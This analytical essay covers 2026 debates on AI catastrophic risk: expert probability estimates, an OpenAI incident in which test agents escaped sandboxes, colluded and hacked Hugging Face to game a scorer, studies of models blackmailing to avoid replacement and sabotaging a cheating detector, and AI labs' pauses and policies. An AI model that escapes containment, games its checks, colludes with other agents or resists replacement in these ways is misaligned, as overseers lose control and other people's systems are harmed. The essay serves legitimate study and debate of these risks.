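| Bengio | 2023 | Catastrophic outcome | None | About 20% |
| Yudkowsky | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None | Near-certain, no figure |
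| LeCun | October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None | Not worried, no figure |

### Why nobody can average these figures

Averaging the probabilities in the table would be meaningless because the people listed answered different questions. Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much the probability depends on which outcome is being estimated. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

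Time limits matter just as much. In 2024 Hinton put the existential risk at more than 50%, without a deadline, so he may seem to have become much calmer since. But a risk of 10% per decade adds up. If it stayed constant, the chance of extinction within n decades would be:

1 − 0.9^n

This passes 50% in the seventh decade, so Hinton could hold both views without contradicting himself. But a constant risk is an odd assumption for a technology that changes so quickly, and he may instead have changed his mind.

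Some of the figures are also conditional. Christiano's 50% estimate applies only if developers take the fastest path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thought there was a 20% chance of that and put the risk at 10% otherwise. His overall estimate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%, so listing it as 50% would overstate it nearly threefold.

Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single figures for a related reason. One person may put the risk at 50% because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think governments could prevent it but won't. The second person has much more reason to campaign for new laws. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if people mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on preventing a disaster they could have stopped. On their If Anyone Builds It website, they also reject the 99.999% that Hinton has attributed to Yudkowsky, calling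 it "an insane degree of confidence".

These people are also not a representative sample. The AI Impacts survey, which found a median of 10%, is better evidence of what researchers in general think. Even Hinton has told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

The figures are still useful for working out which precautions a person should support. With the invented costs in the earlier break-even table, someone at 10% should easily support testing and licensing, and would be exactly at the break-even point for a long moratorium. One person's estimates for two periods can also show how they expect the danger to change. Christiano put the risk at 4% for the first year and 15% for three years, which implies a risk of about 6% in each of the next two years if nothing has gone wrong before then, so he expected the danger to grow.

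People can sound alarmed for reasons other than the danger itself. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. LeCun also has a financial interest, so the same caution applies to him. Events that outsiders have investigated are better evidence about the size of the danger than either side's motives.

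### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full abilities, and was running them as agents in sandboxes. The agents escaped and, according to a technical report by OpenAI, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level access and copied private code. Nobody had asked them to do this; they were looking for ways to pass the test.

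Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other without permission, and some reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It shut the service down, made some repairs and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity again until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

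*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

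The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents had wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they tried to make stolen answers look legitimate. Some ended their runs early to gather information for the others. But the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

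Impossible tasks contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report also covers earlier and later events. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its claims, so the account of what went wrong during training comes from the company alone. Much of that account is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable.

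### Bad engineering or a warning

LeCun blames poor human oversight and system design. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly held OpenAI's management responsible.

In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that this and similar incidents caused "very small-scale harms", but that very powerful systems with the same faults might cause irreversible ones. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

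*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's view that even without a malicious user, AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. He says present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being.

| Finding | Which explanation it fits better |
|---|---|
| Staff saw an alarm in June and let the test continue | Bad engineering |
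| OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in products | Bad engineering |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Bad engineering |
| Agents in separate tests cooperated without permission | A warning about stronger systems |
| Agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer | A warning about stronger systems |
| Cheating became more common during training | A warning about stronger systems |
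| Most tasks under discussion had no known solution | Both |

LeCun's weakest claim is that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had asked them to find and exploit flaws in the programs it gave them, and reports that they looked for ways to cheat instead. He would be closer to the truth if he meant that they did what training had rewarded. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward made similar behaviour more likely.

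The agents did not need to be hostile for this to happen. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That supports both LeCun's view that AI has no natural wish to dominate and Russell's argument that a system can do harm without such a wish, because the harm helps it reach its goal.

The two explanations are compatible, because a leaky sandbox accounts for how the agents got out and training accounts for why they tried. In simplified form, the expected number of escapes is:

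N × a × b

The expected number of escapes is N × a × b, where N is the number of runs, a is the chance that an agent tries to get out, and b is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a company does a million runs, one agent in 1,000 tries and one attempt in 100 succeeds, it should expect ten escapes. Better training that made attempts a hundred times rarer would reduce this to 0.1. But if a later model were more skilled and half its attempts succeeded, the number would rise to five, even with the better training. The formula also leaves out communication between agents, which made matters worse in July because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

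Hinton and Bengio accept both explanations. The October letter they signed blamed poor security and warned of unintended goals. They disagree with LeCun about whether better sandboxes would be enough. Researchers told Axios that better sandboxes would not be enough, because agents are becoming more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

### What would separate the two explanations

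The most useful test would be to fix the containment and count how often agents still try to get out. If LeCun is right, attempts should become rare once companies give agents clear limits and tasks they can solve. Christiano would expect agents to keep looking for shortcuts if they have learned to seek high scores. He argues that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Counting only successful escapes would not settle the question, because a strong sandbox could block thousands of attempts.

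Researchers could also watch for the two things missing in July. If agents in a well-run environment began to treat people as obstacles, LeCun would find it hard to attribute this to the sandbox. Christiano's fear would look less reasonable if much stronger models went for years without treating people that way.

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across every major AI company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those incidents may have been less serious, but they make it harder to treat the July attack as a freak event. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders study the worst ones, including what "motives" led to the behaviour and how training produced them. The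 findings could inform both LeCun's supporters and Christiano's.

### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into computers outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that ordinary precautions work. But the model itself was the same, so the higher rate of break-ins would return if someone removed the precautions.

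In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Although nobody had told the models to consider blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

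Critics object that the setting invites this behaviour. The researchers put a secret, a threat and a deadline in a few emails and left the model hardly any other way to avoid replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary office. A model might also recognise the story as a test and play the part. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing a part, although a model's statement about its own beliefs may be wrong. It also raises the possibility that models behave better in tests than in use. The scenario is still artificial, and the researchers knew of no such case outside their experiments.

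*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied whether learning to cheat makes a model misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts.

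The researchers taught the model the tricks themselves and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, which is the experiment's obvious weakness. But the experiment resembles a situation OpenAI discovered after July, in which training had rewarded cheating by accident. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, which is encouraging for people who think of safety as engineering.

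These rates show that present training methods can produce deception and sabotage that nobody requested, and that changes to instructions or training can make such behavior much rarer. They don't measure how often AI misbehaves in daily use. Antena 3 reports that Christiano also cites an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source software package. This single example shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

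### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Misuse needs a different kind of experiment, one that measures how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the most direct test in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted practical tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

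In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. The result supports LeCun's claim that written instructions are no substitute for laboratory skill.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that AI gave no help. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

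The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models, and someone using a model from late 2026 might get better advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not enabled beginners to make biological weapons by the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about the present. Researchers would have to repeat it with current models to find out whether the result still holds.

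### Who changed their mind

Ajeya Cotra comes closest to having changed her mind because of the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. But she was already working on AI risk, and her surprise doesn't necessarily mean she changed her estimate of the probability of extinction.

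Christiano has become more worried during 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months", according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The incidents were part of the reason. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote that they suggested the risks of misaligned agents were no longer merely theoretical, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

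The speed of progress seems to have affected him more. In November he pointed to AI's advances in mathematics and to a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI did under 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now does around 40%. He put the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data.

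The attack may have influenced Hinton indirectly, since it was one of the main examples in the lectures that led him to consider earlier dates. However, 24 Chasa attributes the change to Christiano's forecasts. LeCun has not changed his view. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, proof that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown would have changed the median sceptic's view. The July attack showed this only in part, because the agents gained access to other people's computers but OpenAI began to contain them the day after it noticed them.

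Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why the same event can leave two people as far apart as before. It multiplies a person's odds of a catastrophe by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming to how likely it would be otherwise. Suppose two people think an attack like the one in July is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. One who started at 20% should move to about 43%, while a sceptic who started at 0.12% should move only to about 0.36%. LeCun would presumably put the ratio close to 1, because a badly built sandbox would leak whether or not a catastrophe were coming, so he would have little or no reason to change his estimate.

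## What the laboratories did when care had a cost

A company that stops training a model loses time to its rivals, whereas a researcher can state a probability of disaster without giving anything up. The company's conduct is therefore some evidence of how firmly it believes in the caution it calls for. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up days or weeks for safety. But both also handed more of their research to AI, and Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required it to give up much more.

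### Pauses and a shelved model

In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from OpenAI, attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

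Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement. The lull ended two weeks after he wrote, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they found.

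The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs training without internet access. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

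OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost a month or two of sales.

Anthropic made its largest sacrifice without any known incident prompting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

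The real loss may be smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the time. A company also has commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft. But it is harder to explain as publicity that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

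### Fourteen days between generations

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

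A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster, however. A 14-day wait adds about 16% to a generation that takes 90 days, but would double the time if AI cut the work to 14 days. Ord argued that runaway growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, and a waiting period would prevent that. The rule has gaps, because older models can continue the research during the wait, and a company could improve a model in steps too small to count as a new frontier model.

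### What the companies did not give up

Before February 2026 Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). A pause would set Anthropic back most in a close race, and the new policy doesn't require one there. The November delay shows that Anthropic will still sometimes wait. But managers decide whether to make a voluntary delay, so outsiders can't say in advance when the company has to stop, as they could under a pledge.

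Automation of research also continued. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that AI was "writing most of the code at major AI companies". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. More than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security.

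The pauses therefore delayed particular models while companies kept expanding the process that Amodei fears could accelerate out of control. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the first of these measures to restrict that process directly.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and sets no common auditor or test method. A company could receive a bad audit and release the model anyway. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases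 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

| Date in 2026 | Action | Level of care |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Retreat from a self-imposed 3 |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause part of their training | 4, for a few weeks |
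| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 4, for 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Self-imposed 3 |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 2, voluntary |
| September and October | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, then agrees to assessment by METR | 2, voluntary |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts the 14-day wait | 4, for as long as it chooses |

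### Why each company keeps going

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this round of commitments, Amodei (2026) blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards.

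The invented points used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma make the problem clear:

| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Firm A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each firm gains 1 point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

A law could change this by making racing expensive. If inspectors catch a violator with probability q and the penalty is F points, racing stops paying when:

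q × F > 1

With a penalty of 5 points, inspectors need to catch more than one violator in five to deter violations. Embedded evaluators, who have the same access as employees, would catch more of them. The accord provides for outside auditors but sets no penalty, so a company that is caught risks only damage to its reputation.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose the penalty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Regulators could ban the release of a model they judged too dangerous, which would be level 3, and the speed limits would be level 4.

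On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof that safeguards are adequate before each increase in capability. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But OpenAI has not said what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to the Chinese edition of the same report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Without a government role or penalties, the proposal leaves the incentives in the table unchanged. A private agreement to slow down could also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal.

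An American law would not bind Chinese companies. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei accepts that a deal with an authoritarian government must allow for secret violations, which means a low q. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He still wants a pause followed by an international agreement, and would resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

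### Where the table misleads

Companies can slow down a little and watch what their rivals do, rather than make the single all-or-nothing choice shown in the table. OpenAI, for example, lost 11 days but did not lose the whole market.

Restraint can also be worthwhile when firms face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a one-in-three chance of another, and that once either firm races, both will race in every later round. If both slow down throughout, each earns 4.5 points on average. A firm that races at once earns 4 points now and an average of 0.5 later, for the same total. If the chance of another round is higher than one in three, slowing down earns more. A firm that expects the next model to settle the contest permanently has little reason to think about later rounds, so belief in an imminent intelligence explosion makes cooperation harder.

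The points also leave out the danger to the firm itself. If a disaster would take 20 points from a firm, racing for a 1-point gain leaves the firm worse off when its own racing adds more than 5 percentage points to the probability of disaster. A firm that believed its racing added that much risk would slow down on its own, without a treaty.

### Dissent from staff and other researchers

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

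In November Bengio asked laboratory staff to do more than sign letters. He said that those who care about humanity and democracy should "reconsider what they're doing now", according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He included safety researchers, who he thinks contribute to the race in some ways. He wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, at least level 4, and has moved LawZero's research towards goals that could have an effect sooner.

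If his appeal persuades the most careful employees to leave, less careful ones will run the tests. But safety work can also speed up a race. OpenAI, for example, resumed training as soon as its security staff had made the repairs. Whether a particular researcher should stay depends on whether managers would have waited without those repairs or gone ahead anyway.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He urged the industry to leave its "default path", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang later pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse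 model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on customers instead of self-improvement. Meta did act by delaying Muse, but the call to other laboratories is another proposal with no penalty for ignoring it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some readers took Wang's message as a sales pitch, according to Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics had a better argument after a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. A month later Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states are free to exceed.

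The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching AI closely and mostly distrusts the industry. Reed Albergotti of Semafor explains the companies' interest more simply. He says each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how laboratories will earn a profit. By the same reasoning, a slowdown would reduce orders for Nvidia's chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes one.

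Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This weakens the claim that restraint always costs a company dearly, but it doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the company also joined a major share index that day and a broker recommended the stock.

We therefore can't tell from a company's conduct what its leaders believe. They may race because they think the danger is small, or because they think a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer. Amodei holds the second view and calls it a "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this approach also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence. Leaders might likewise pause because they fear a disaster, lawsuits or the theft of their models' weights.

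A binding commitment would be more informative. If a company said in advance which test result would make it stop, and let an outside evaluator run the test and publish the result, outsiders could see whether it stopped when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic's January decision won't meet that standard, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress but has not said what progress would be enough.
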